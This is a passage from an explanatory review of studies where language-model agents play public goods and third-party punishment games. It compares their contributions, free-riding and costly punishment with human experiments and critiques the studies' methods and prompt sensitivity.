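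This hardly affects the comparison for Llama, whose agents chose the institution in all but 2 of 525 decisions and contributed about as much there as people did. People joined gradually, as they saw that members were earning more, while Llama agents joined almost unanimously from the start. The share of people who chose the institution also varied by city, from 63.9% in Oxford to 96.5% in Zurich in the final round of the replication by Lo Iacono and colleagues.

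In SanctSim, o1-mini systematically chose the group without enforcement, but o3-mini chose the group with enforcement every time at its medium setting and in 70.48% of decisions at its high setting. The five reasoning versions chose enforcement about 58% of the time on average, nearly the same as GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking among simulated agents, therefore overgeneralizes when it cites SanctSim as evidence that reasoning models systematically chose the group without enforcement.

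### How contributions changed over 15 rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. Contributions rose among the four models that answer directly. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 by the sixth. In o1-mini's groups, contributions fell as agents left the institution, eventually reaching zero.

At its low and medium settings, o3-mini hardly changed. In one medium run, every agent joined the institution, gave exactly 10 tokens and sanctioned nobody in all 15 rounds. Each earned 46 tokens a round, 6 short of the maximum. A member that gave 20 while the others gave 10 would lose 7.71 tokens unless others rewarded it, so it is hard for any one agent to start giving more. The record in each prompt may also encourage repetition because it includes the agent's own recent reasons, and the agent's explanations in the first and last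 rounds are nearly the same.

The fourth pattern, swings between cooperation and free-riding, appeared in o1-preview and in o3-mini at its high setting, the only two versions with a single run. Averaging over five runs smooths out swings that happen at different times, so a single run will tend to look less stable even if the model behaves no differently. In a group of seven, one agent that drops from 20 tokens to nothing lowers the average by 2.86 tokens in a single run, but by only 0.57 in an average over five runs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite their budget as the reason for the single runs. That may explain the choice for o1-preview, which cost $55.49 per run, but a run of o3-mini at its high setting cost $8.39, little more than the $7.16 for GPT-4o, which had five runs.

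### Where the free-riding happened

The average contributions combine both groups, but other figures suggest that almost all free-riding happened outside the sanctioning institution. In the run with o3-mini at its high setting, agents stayed outside in 31 of 105 decisions and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 31. The two counts were 55 and 54 for o1-preview, and 378 and 364 out of 525 for o1-mini. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs in six further runs with o1-mini, the share of free-riding was always within three percentage points of the share of agents outside the institution, although both shares varied widely.

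If agents outside the institution gave nothing, those inside gave an average of about 18 tokens in the o3-mini run and about 19 with either o1 model. These are upper limits, since any contributions from outside would lower them. People behaved similarly, giving 18.3 tokens inside and 2.9 outside. Gürerk found that 27.1% of those who moved into the institution immediately switched from giving nothing to giving everything. The o1-mini agents therefore seem to have differed from people mainly in which group they settled in.

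An o1-mini agent whose explanations appear in the appendix shows how a group that allows punishment might lose members. It joined the sanctioning institution in the first round because sanctions could encourage others to contribute, and it gave 10 tokens, half of what it had. Others then punished it so heavily that it ended the round with negative earnings. In the second round it moved to the sanction-free group and gave nothing, and in the third and sixth rounds it still cited its loss as a reason to stay there.

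People faced a similar deterrent in the first round of the 2006 experiment, when members of the institution earned 38.1 tokens on average, against 44.4 in the other group. Free-riders earned 30.2 tokens inside and 49.7 outside. But enough members stayed and kept contributing that, from the fifth round on, a high contributor inside earned more than a free-rider outside, which gave non-members a reason to join. In an o1-mini group that has largely abandoned the institution, agents no longer see anyone profiting from membership.

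### Do agents pay to punish?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude from the ratios of punishment to reward that language models prefer rewards, and they question whether the models understand deterrence. But a ratio of 0.06 could mean that agents punished very little or that they rewarded a lot.

Earnings help to tell these apart. A reward moves one token from one member to another and leaves the group's total unchanged. A punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The average agent therefore earns

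40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (average number of punishment tokens spent)

per round. The gap between the first two terms and actual earnings shows roughly how much the agents punished.

| Model | Earnings if nobody had punished | Actual earnings | Implied punishment tokens per member of the institution, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.23 | 48.07 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.23 | 46.83 | 1.1 |
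| GPT-4o-mini | 48.93 | 41.40 | 3.2 |
| o1-mini | 43.23 | 39.83 | 3.0 |
| o3-mini, high | 47.54 | 36.95 | 3.8 |

The last column gives rough upper limits, since errors such as sending a reward to an agent that does not exist would also destroy tokens, but most of these models were clearly willing to pay for punishment. By the same calculation, people in the institution spent about 2.4 punishment tokens each in the first round and almost none by the end. Agents running o3-mini at its high setting punished so much that they would have been better off if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o agents gave 5 fewer tokens on average than Llama agents but earned slightly more because they hardly punished.

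GPT-4o and Llama agents also had little reason to punish, because no agent on either model gave 5 tokens or fewer. One Llama agent said it would reward full contributors and "potentially punish those who have not, if there were any". A low ratio in such a group doesn't show that its members would refuse to punish a free-rider.

But the absence of free-riders can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini agents also never gave 5 tokens or fewer, yet they appear to have punished about as much as o1-mini agents did. Gürerk reports that among people, the ratio of punishments to rewards stayed fairly stable as both declined, so people still favoured punishment after most of them had begun to contribute fully. A direct test would place a programmed free-rider in a Llama group and record whether the other agents paid to punish it.

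Agents can also deter free-riding by withholding rewards from those who do it. In a group of seven full contributors, an agent gains 15.43 tokens by giving nothing. If each of the other six normally sends 3 reward tokens to every full contributor and none to a free-rider, that agent loses 18 tokens, more than it gained. The group loses nothing when everyone contributes, because each member spends 18 tokens on rewards and receives 18. Llama agents may have spent roughly this much, since 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round and a punishment-to-reward ratio of 0.06 imply about 18 reward tokens.

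Those rewards could have deterred agents from free riding only if an agent that stopped contributing would have lost them. One Llama agent planned to "reward all agents equally" because all had contributed the maximum. In that case, rewards that depend on contributions look the same as rewards given to everyone regardless.

Among people, rewards worked poorly. Gürerk found that each punishment token a person received was associated with a rise of 0.44 tokens in that person's next contribution, while rewards had no statistically significant effect. In a further experiment, contributions in a group that could reward but not punish started fairly high but fell to low levels. Llama agents maintained nearly full contributions while relying mainly on rewards, though they played only 15 rounds and could always punish.

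### The reasons the agents gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort thousands of the agents' written justifications into 15 categories, such as risk aversion, moral considerations and free-riding. A text could receive more than one label. When agents explained their contributions, 91.5% of the texts from the four increasingly cooperative models included an argument about fostering cooperation, compared with 28.1% of those from o1-mini. Free-riding appeared in 0.1% of the four models' texts and 28.3% of o1-mini's, and appeals to the Nash equilibrium or rational self-interest appeared in 3.6% and 35.9%.

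Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a contrast between pro-social and self-interested reasoning, but the cooperative agents cited their own interests too. Economic reasons, such as maximising payoffs, appeared in 94.5% of their justifications for choosing a group, the same share as for o1-mini. The difference was that the cooperative agents also mentioned the benefits of cooperation or the chance to influence others. Moral considerations appeared in only 1% of their explanations for contributing but in 35.2% of those for rewarding and punishing.

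GPT-4o was one of the models in the experiment and judged its own explanations along with the other models'. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked some labels by hand and cite earlier work in which language models agreed well with human readers, but they give no rate of agreement for their own data. Some entries in their tables have no confidence interval and give identical percentages for different patterns, which makes it doubtful that they measured those patterns separately.

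The labels may also partly restate the behaviour they are meant to explain. If an agent writes that contributing nothing maximises its payoff, it has described free-riding, so GPT-4o will label the statement as free-riding whatever led to the choice. And since o1-mini is the only model that shows the declining pattern, the comparison could reflect how it writes as much as a difference between cooperation and defection.

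An agent's written statements do not always match its actions. One o1-preview agent stated that it would contribute 20 tokens and then gave 10. It also gave conflicting accounts of round 8, contributing nothing in the sanction-free group in one and everything in the institution in another. The texts show which arguments each model produces when asked to justify a choice, but they are weak evidence of what caused the choice.

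### What happened when the rules changed

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the payoffs or the wording of the prompt, but only with Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and with a single run for each variation.

| Variation | Llama: average contribution | o1-mini: average contribution | o1-mini: share in the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 18.71 | 5.39 | 28.0% |
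| Multiplier of 1.2 | 18.73 | 3.95 | 26.7% |
| Multiplier of 2.5 | 18.80 | 1.43 | 12.4% |
| One token removes only 1 | 18.80 | 6.14 | 35.2% |
| Three tokens to remove 3 | 18.47 | 3.33 | 20.0% |

Llama agents gave almost all their tokens even when punishment was weak or expensive, so their cooperation probably did not depend on the threat of large fines. They gave 94.7% of a 10-token endowment and 85.8% of a 40-token endowment.

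The o1-mini agents contributed little in every version, but their results varied more. They gave less with a multiplier of 2.5 than under the original rules, even though the higher multiplier makes cooperation more profitable and reduces the gain from withholding a token from 0.77 to 0.64. Each version was run only once, so chance could explain this. When the endowment was 10 tokens, they contributed about half of it and chose the institution 50.5% of the time. The measured free-riding rate in that version, 51.4%, is hard to compare with the others because the cut-off stayed at 5 tokens, which was now half the endowment.

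The reworded prompt described the game as a community project in which members invest, and called the two groups "Independent" and "Accountable". Free-riding by o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, although they chose the institution almost exactly as often as before. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider this a modest change that leaves the main result intact, since o1-mini still cooperated far less than Llama. But a drop of a third is large enough that the original wording may have contributed to o1-mini's low scores. The new wording mentions the second endowment only for the Accountable group, yet o1-mini agents did not choose that group more often, so the prospect of those tokens seems to have had little influence on their choice.

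### Newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published results from SanctSim with newer models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues later used different games in *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas*, and found that recent models consistently defected when they played only once, with or without reasoning switched on. When an agent plays only once, others have no later chance to respond to its choice, so this result does not show which group newer models would join over 15 rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested costly punishment but did not report a choice between groups. It found that punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison.

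## Does the option to punish raise contributions, and whom do agents punish?

The option to punish raises contributions in most experiments with people. Two 2026 studies ran the same public goods game with and without punishment on small open-weight models, and neither found a comparable rise. With punishment, contributions mostly fell or showed no clear change, and some models punished generous members more than selfish ones. The reason is unclear, partly because some agents may never have learned that others had punished them.

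### Contributions with and without punishment

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The rules follow Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's experiment. Four agents stay together for ten rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to put in a shared pot, and each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In the version with punishment, agents then see what the others gave and can assign each of them up to ten points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target.

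| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |

Contributions fell at all six sizes. If rises and falls were equally likely, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time, but the falls are small and Teo gives no margins of error for them.

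Much of the contrast with people comes from the games without punishment. People's contributions had decayed to 3 tokens by the final round, which left room for a rise of 12. The agents' contributions did not decay. Agents on the 7-billion model gave 15.56 tokens in the final round, so punishment could have added at most 4.44, and none of the six models had room for the full human increase. However, lack of room cannot explain a fall in contributions. It also cannot explain why, in this comparison, no model with punishment reached the 15.2 tokens that people gave.

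Teo also ran the game without punishment under 360 combinations of settings, and these runs suggest why the agents gave so much. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a text-continuing model to follow requests, had the largest effect on opening contributions. If the regression measures contributions as a share of the endowment, as its other figures suggest, instruction-tuned models gave about 5 tokens more than untuned models at the start and about 3 tokens more in the second half of the game. Model size did not significantly affect opening contributions, but the largest models settled about 2 tokens below the smallest. The comparison with punishment used only instruction-tuned models. Untuned models start lower, so punishment might have had more room to raise their contributions.

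*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, by Raad Bin Tareaf, uses the same group size, number of rounds, payoffs and cost of punishment. The game is one of five in the SILICA benchmark. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, with 30 runs per model for most of the basic games. One small reasoning model completed too few public goods games to be counted. The table shows how much the other eleven contributed when they could not punish.

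| Model | First round, share of endowment | Final round, share of endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| People | 50% | 15% |

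When agents could punish, final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that could be tested, in one case by 10.6 tokens, or 53% of the endowment. The two untested models are probably Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, because their agents never punished, their contributions did not change, and the statistical procedure leaves out comparisons in which every value is the same.

Both studies tested the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, with opposite results. In Teo's games without punishment, the smaller model ended up contributing 78% of the endowment and the larger 62%. In Bin Tareaf's, the smaller ended up contributing 48% and the larger 79%. The payoffs were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, the software settings or chance. For each model, the gap between the two studies is larger than any of the falls in Teo's comparison above.

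### Whom did the agents punish?

Teo calculated how much the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it gave. This slope is negative if low contributors received more punishment and positive if high contributors did. The table also shows whether agents that received more punishment in one round punished others more in the next.

| Model size | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Correlation between punishment received and punishment dealt next |
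|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Agents on three of the six models punished higher contributors more. Teo compares this with the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities, but the two measures differ. Herrmann and colleagues compared each target with the person who punished it, whereas the slope compares targets with one another. For example, suppose an agent gives 20 tokens, punishes a member who gave 15 and spares one who gave 5. This makes the slope more positive, even though both members gave less than the agent.

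Teo argues that this punishment is a reflex, because it appears in the first round, before anyone has a grievance. That holds for the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models. Agents on the 7-billion model punished low contributors at first and high contributors later, so something during the game must have changed whom they punished, unless the first-round figure is noise. Teo warns that the slopes also change considerably with the prompt's wording and calls for a replication.

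Contributions fell most with the 3-billion-parameter model, whose agents punished generous and selfish members about equally. But they also fell slightly with the 32-billion-parameter model, whose agents mostly punished selfish members, so poor targeting does not predict where contributions fell.

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) report more about whom agents punish. They had agents running on four models play a public goods game based on Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Agents could punish in every run, so the results cannot show whether the option to punish raises contributions. Agents contributed something in 84.8% of decisions, and 52% of punishments targeted members who had contributed at least the group average.

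Agents may have been targeting low contributors even though 52% of punishment fell on members who gave at least the group average. Most members of a cooperative group give that much, so even random punishment would often hit them. If three members give the same amount and the fourth gives nothing, an agent choosing targets at random would punish an average-or-above contributor 75% of the time. The 52% is therefore weaker evidence of widespread antisocial punishment than it appears, but about half of the punishment was still undeserved by the group's own standard.

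SILICA's main results show how much agents spent on punishment but not whom they punished. The Qwen3-4B results suggest that some targets were full contributors. Without punishment, these agents contributed everything in both the first and last rounds. When they could punish, some paid to do so, and the earliest targets were full contributors unless the prospect of punishment had lowered first-round contributions.

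### Did the agents know that others had punished them?

A free-rider can respond to punishment only if it knows about it. Teo's appendix reproduces what it describes as the complete prompts. The requests for a contribution give the basic rules, what everyone contributed in earlier rounds and what the agent earned, but they don't mention punishment. The option to punish appears only in a separate request after the contributions are in. Since the model retains nothing between calls, an agent deciding what to contribute would not know that punishment existed.

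A punished agent might notice that it earned less than it should have, given its contributions, if the program subtracted the losses before reporting earnings. In the printed example, two rounds of earnings exactly match the payoff formula with no deduction, but the example may come from a game without punishment. If the program showed agents nothing else, Teo tested whether they change their behaviour after an unexplained loss, or after no visible event. Fehr and Gächter's students, by contrast, knew about punishment before they contributed.

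The prompts also weaken the finding on retaliation. The request for a punishment decision lists the current round's contributions and the price of a point, and states that targets will not know who punished them, but it omits what others did to the agent earlier. An agent without that information has no reason to retaliate, so the design would produce correlations near zero even with a model inclined to retaliate. The correlations support Teo's view that revenge did not cause the antisocial punishment in these runs, but they leave open whether these models would retaliate if they knew who had punished them.

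Another problem is that the program that reads the replies recorded a punishment of zero when it could not find a number in an agent's answer. Teo therefore treats the recorded total as a lower limit on punishment but expects little effect on the slopes and correlations. Random failures would still pull both towards zero, because they replace real punishments with zeros. If high contributors' names or amounts made replies harder for the program to read, the distortion could go in either direction.

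Liu, Shang and colleagues found that agents that had just been punished contributed no more in the next period than agents that had not. In the Zurich experiment, partners who had held something back usually gave more after punishment. The comparison with Zurich is uneven because about half of the punished agents were already giving at least the average and had little to correct. A fairer test would follow only the low contributors after punishment.

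### Does punishment cause contributions to fall?

Bin Tareaf found that contributions fell furthest in the models whose agents spent the most on punishment. The rank correlation across eleven models was −0.84, where −1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round.

Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so a group whose agents spend an average of 2.5 points per round loses 10 tokens per member each round. Under full cooperation, this would cut average earnings from 32 tokens to 22, only 2 more than if nobody contributed or punished. People in the 2006 experiment began punishing at a similar rate but had almost stopped by the end. The Gemini agents in the donor game also punished often without becoming more cooperative.

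Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. The correlation is consistent with that, but several other processes could produce it:

- Falling contributions could cause the punishment. If contributions drop for some other reason, agents see more low contributors and punish more.
- A third trait could cause both. A model that misunderstands the game may spend tokens on pointless punishment and also respond to the longer rules by contributing less.
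- Contributions have limits. Agents on Gemma 2 ended at 99% of the endowment without punishment and could fall a long way but hardly rise. Those on Qwen3-32B ended at zero and could not fall.

The eleven models are not independent either, since seven belong to Alibaba's Qwen line. Models trained by the same company on similar data may share both habits, so the p-value of 0.001 overstates the strength of the evidence.

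Contributions did not change in the two models that never punished, but this gives little support to a causal reading because their agents gave the same amount in every run. Qwen3-8B agents always gave everything, which left no free-riders to punish, and Qwen3-14B agents always gave exactly half.

A better method is to change how much a given model punishes and leave everything else alone. Liu, Shang and colleagues came close to this. They ran 268 combinations of a model and a set of prompts, each with and without an extra sentence in every agent's profile. In one version, the sentence described agents as willing to spend to make a point, even at their own expense. They tried 26 wordings of each rule to reduce the influence of any one phrase.

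| Rule added to every agent's profile | Change in how often agents contributed | Change in punishments per run (6.7 without the rule) | Change in average credits given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend to make a point | −2.7 percentage points | +15.6 | +1.45 |
| Dislike earning less than others | +0.4 | +4.6 | +1.26 |
| Match what others are expected to give | +12.0 | −3.6 | +0.98 |

The rule about making a point more than tripled the number of punishments. Agents contributed slightly less often but gave more on average, so whether the extra punishment helped depends on the measure. It did not cause the collapse in contributions that the correlation in SILICA might suggest. The larger average contribution does not prove that punishment works, because a sentence about being willing to spend could directly encourage agents to contribute more.

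The rule about matching others had the clearest benefit. Agents contributed more often even though they punished about half as much.

### Why might punishment fail to work?

Several explanations fit the falling contributions, and each study can test only some of them.

| Possible reason | Teo | Bin Tareaf | Liu, Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents punish the wrong members | Yes on three models, no on the largest | Main results do not show targets | About half of punishments hit members giving the average or more |
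| Punished agents do not give more | No test, and agents may not have known | No test on individual agents | No increase in the next period |
| Contributions are already high | Limits any rise | Limits any rise on most models | Agents contributed in 84.8% of decisions |
| Agents do not adjust between rounds | Some evidence, from games without punishment | Contributions changed on eight of eleven models | Contributions became less frequent over time |

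High contributions can explain why punishment had little effect, but not why it made matters worse. In Bin Tareaf's games without punishment, eight of the eleven models ended up contributing more than 75% of the endowment, so their contributions could not rise as much as humans' did. Qwen3-32B gives a better test because it is the only one of the eleven whose agents free-ride without punishment.

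Teo favours the last explanation, in which a model recognises the kind of game, adopts a level of cooperation that its training associates with that kind of game, and keeps to it. The best evidence is that when the prompt announced the final round, agents on the 32-billion-parameter model went on giving their usual amount at all but one of the temperature settings tested. People usually give less in the last round, since there is no future cooperation left to protect.

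The same model could adjust to others when Teo told each agent what the other three would give and asked for its own contribution. For each extra token from the others, agents on the 32-billion model gave another 0.47 to 0.70, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who match others' contributions. Agents on the 1.5-billion model gave only 0.12 to 0.23. When agents on the larger model played together, however, their contributions did not show the decline seen in people.

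Steady contributions are weak evidence that agents fail to learn, because four agents that start at the same level and match one another have no reason to change. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, agents on Gemma 2 went from contributing half of the endowment to nearly all of it in ten rounds, which is evidence against a general inability to adjust. Contributions can also fall in this game, as they did from 48% to 7% when Bin Tareaf replaced the language models with a simple program that imitates people's conditional cooperation.

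These explanations can also combine. Agents on Teo's largest model chose mostly suitable targets, but if a target did not know it had been punished, or knew and did not react, choosing better targets would make no difference. A researcher could distinguish these two possibilities by having a program always punish the lowest contributor, then telling only half of the targets why they lost tokens.

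### How much depends on the prompt?

Teo repeated the punishment games with four names for the same costly points, to check whether a word like "punishment" discouraged cooperation by itself. The table, calculated from Teo's figures, shows how much final contributions changed from the version without punishment. The "deduction" column contains the results of the main comparison.

| Model size | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
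|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −2.20 | −3.21 | −3.65 | −1.91 |
| 7 billion | −1.97 | +0.47 | −2.49 | −2.99 |
| 14 billion | −2.18 | −4.74 | −6.55 | −1.77 |
| 32 billion | −0.51 | −2.52 | −2.14 | −0.03 |

On three of the four models, contributions were highest when the prompt used "punishment", the harshest word tested. Teo concludes that the economic cost of the penalties, not their name, reduced cooperation. A simple aversion to the word can't explain these results, but the label does matter. On the 14-billion-parameter model, agents gave 10.70 tokens under one name and 5.92 under another, a gap more than twice as large as the fall in the main comparison. Contributions were still lower with the option to punish in fifteen of the sixteen results, so there is stronger evidence that the option does not raise contributions much than there is for how much, if at all, it lowers them.

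Bin Tareaf tested a wider range of changes, many of them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Reversing the order of the two options reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Instructing Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced it by 99 points, from complete cooperation to almost none. Both Qwen models had seemed perfectly steady in the public goods game, so their steadiness under one prompt is weak evidence of how they would behave under another.

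In the public goods game itself, agents on Qwen2.5-7B gave an extra 21% of their endowment, or 4.2 tokens, when the program laid out their personal profile as a table instead of a sentence. That is more than any fall in Teo's main comparison. But across the three games that allowed a test, changes that just rearranged the same information had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to what agents knew or how they should think, such as giving them selfish profiles, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

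Bin Tareaf started from the version without punishment and changed one feature at a time. The tests therefore show that cooperation is fragile, but not whether the effect of punishment is also fragile. Finding out would require running the game with and without punishment under each prompt and checking whether the difference between them changes.

### Do agents punish unfairness towards others?

In a public goods game, a member may punish a free-rider in response to their own loss or in the hope of gaining from the free-rider's later contributions. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) removes both motives by using a third-party punishment game, in which an observer sees one player treat another unfairly and can pay to punish the unfair player, who is a stranger to them.

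In each trial, two players have earned 30 points together, and the first player either splits them equally or keeps between 16 and 20. The observer has 10 points and can pay a fixed price, between 0 and 9, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The second player gets nothing extra. The six divisions and ten prices give 60 trials. Each trial has new players, so the observer cannot build a reputation or benefit from a change in anyone's behaviour.

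The main study compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with 4,068 agents, 1,017 for each of four models. Liu, Dai and colleagues ran two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and two non-reasoning models, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, in June and July 2025. They gave each agent the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant. Running many agents with varied profiles on the same model makes the estimates for that model precise, but it doesn't show how other models behave.

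Agents punished more than people. After controlling for the unfairness of the division and the price of punishing, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini agents as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The printed figures for DeepSeek-V3 contradict each other. People punished more as the division became less equal, while agents behaved as if there were a threshold. Agents punished far more often at 16 to 14 than at 15 to 15, and their rate then stayed about that high however unfair the division became.

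People were also less willing to punish when it cost more. Cost mattered less to the agents, and those on GPT-3.5 punished more as it rose. To compare the influences, Liu, Dai and colleagues trained a separate prediction program on each group's choices and measured how much each factor changed its predictions. In the table, a positive number means that the factor made punishment more likely, and a negative number means that it made punishment less likely. The last column shows how much each model's agents differed from people on the two influences combined.

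| Group | Influence of reported emotion | Influence of price | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.189 | −0.286 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.567 | −0.229 | 4.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.556 | −0.182 | 5.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.444 | −0.091 | 8.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.079 | 0.142 | 19.00 |

The reasoning models were closer to people, mainly because their agents gave more weight to price. The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is fairer because their versions are dated within about two months of each other. GPT-3.5 is much older than o3-mini, so the gap between them may reflect general progress as much as reasoning. In both families, the reasoning model also gave more weight to emotion, which made it less like people in that respect.

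To measure emotion, each participant or agent rated how positive or negative it felt after seeing a division, and how intense the feeling was. On three of the four models, these ratings predicted the agents' punishment better than people's ratings predicted theirs. But an unfair division may lead an agent both to give a negative rating and to punish, without the rating causing the punishment. A prediction program cannot tell whether the rating is a cause, because the ratings carry much of the same information as the division.

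A second study gives stronger evidence by removing the request for ratings. Agents on all four models punished more when they had to report emotions first, and so did people. The increase was larger for agents than for people on every model except o3-mini, where it was about the same. Another group of people solved simple sums instead of rating their feelings, and they punished less than those who gave ratings. The statistical test for that difference appears to treat each of a person's ten choices as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

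Liu, Dai and colleagues infer that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions, but their experiment shows only that asking about emotion changes those decisions. Once an agent has written that it feels strongly negative, the model chooses based on text that includes that statement, and punishing is a consistent continuation. The question may also suggest that the scene calls for outrage. Asking some agents how another observer would feel, and comparing their decisions, would help separate these possibilities.

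The results add to the evidence from SanctSim that language-model agents, including those on o3-mini, will pay to punish, so unwillingness to pay probably doesn't explain the institution's failure. They also suggest that a model can pick a suitable target when the prompt presents one obvious offender. In a public goods game, an agent must instead compare several contributions and decide what counts as too little. An agent with a low threshold for punishing and little concern for cost could punish small differences severely, which would waste tokens even when it chose the right member. No one has tested whether the same model both picks suitable targets and punishes small differences severely.

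### Do current models behave differently?

The group results above can't be assumed to hold for language models in general, because Teo's paper and SILICA are both single-author studies of small open models. Teo also describes the paper as a working draft. Bin Tareaf says that nothing in SILICA establishes how the most capable models behave, and notes that the human figure for punishment comes from a single experiment. Affonso found that cooperation varies widely across 25 models, which is one reason to expect different results from other models. Unlike Teo's models, many of those 25 defect in the last round of a game with a known end, so they may also be better at anticipating punishment.

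As of late 2026, no study appears to have published separate results for several frontier models comparing contributions with and without the option to punish. The closest is *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3, on simulations of 30 classic social experiments. Each simulation changes one feature of a situation and checks whether the outcome moves in the same direction as it did among people. The outcomes include contributions and penalties, but the main results combine the experiments by field, so they do not show how punishment affected each model's behavior.

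The combined results show that a model's knowledge of the human experiments is a poor guide to how its agents will behave. When Zheng and colleagues described an experiment to GLM-5.3, the best performer, and asked which way the effect would go, it was right 92% of the time. When agents running on the same model took part in the experiment, the effect went the right way in 66% of cases and the wrong way in 21%. The gap was especially wide in behavioural economics. Even if a model correctly predicts that punishment raises contributions, punishment may not raise them in a group of agents running on that model.

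Giving GLM-5.3's agents the model's own prediction before they started did not significantly improve the match, but paraphrasing the instruction that set up their role changed it. The score, which is the share of right directions minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.45 with the original wording and ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 across the paraphrases. The sensitivity to wording that complicates the results from smaller models persists in newer ones.

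## What happens when agents can both punish and copy their more successful peers?

When players copy high earners, those who punish at their own expense tend to die out, because second-order free-riders, who cooperate but don't punish, earn more. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) argues that punishment can still survive under some conditions. Two teams have since studied groups of language-model agents that can both punish and learn from one another. In the first experiment, penalties stopped a free-riding strategy from spreading, but the researchers had written the punishing strategies into the agents' prompts. In the second, groups lasted longer when agents voted on a shared rule, but seeing how their peers fared helped little. The second team did not test its language-model agents without punishment.

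### How punishment can survive imitation

In Boyd and Richerson's model, members of a group decide whether to cooperate and then whether to punish. Each follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. Four strategies matter here:

- A reluctant cooperator free-rides until someone punishes it, then cooperates for good.
- A cooperator-punisher cooperates and punishes free-riders.
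- An easygoing cooperator always cooperates and never punishes, which makes it a second-order free-rider.
- A moralist cooperates and punishes free-riders, members who fail to punish free-riders, and members who let those non-punishers off.

Whether a lone punisher gains overall depends on the size of the group and how long it stays together. Suppose one punisher plays the seven-player game from SanctSim, without its limit on spending, with six reluctant cooperators, who give nothing at first. To cancel the 15.43 tokens that each of them gains by withholding, the punisher must spend 6 tokens on each, or 36 in total. It also loses 15.43 tokens in that round as the only contributor. From then on everyone contributes, and the punisher earns 32 tokens a round instead of 20, so it recovers its losses by the fifth round of full cooperation. In a group of fourteen, it would have thirteen members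 to punish and would need eight rounds.

An easygoing cooperator in the same group would gain the same 12 tokens a round without paying to punish anyone. Henrich and Boyd (2001) write that, as a result, punishment that benefits the punisher may spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency.

Moralists remove the easygoing cooperator's advantage by also punishing members who don't punish. If one member of a group of seven moralists free-rides, the other six can each spend one token to remove three, and the total loss of 18 is enough to cancel the free-rider's gain. A member who contributes but refuses to punish saves one token but loses three if even one moralist punishes the refusal. Large groups are no longer a problem, because the number of punishers grows with the group. In a group of 100 moralists, the other 99 could remove 297 tokens from a free-rider who had gained less than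 20.

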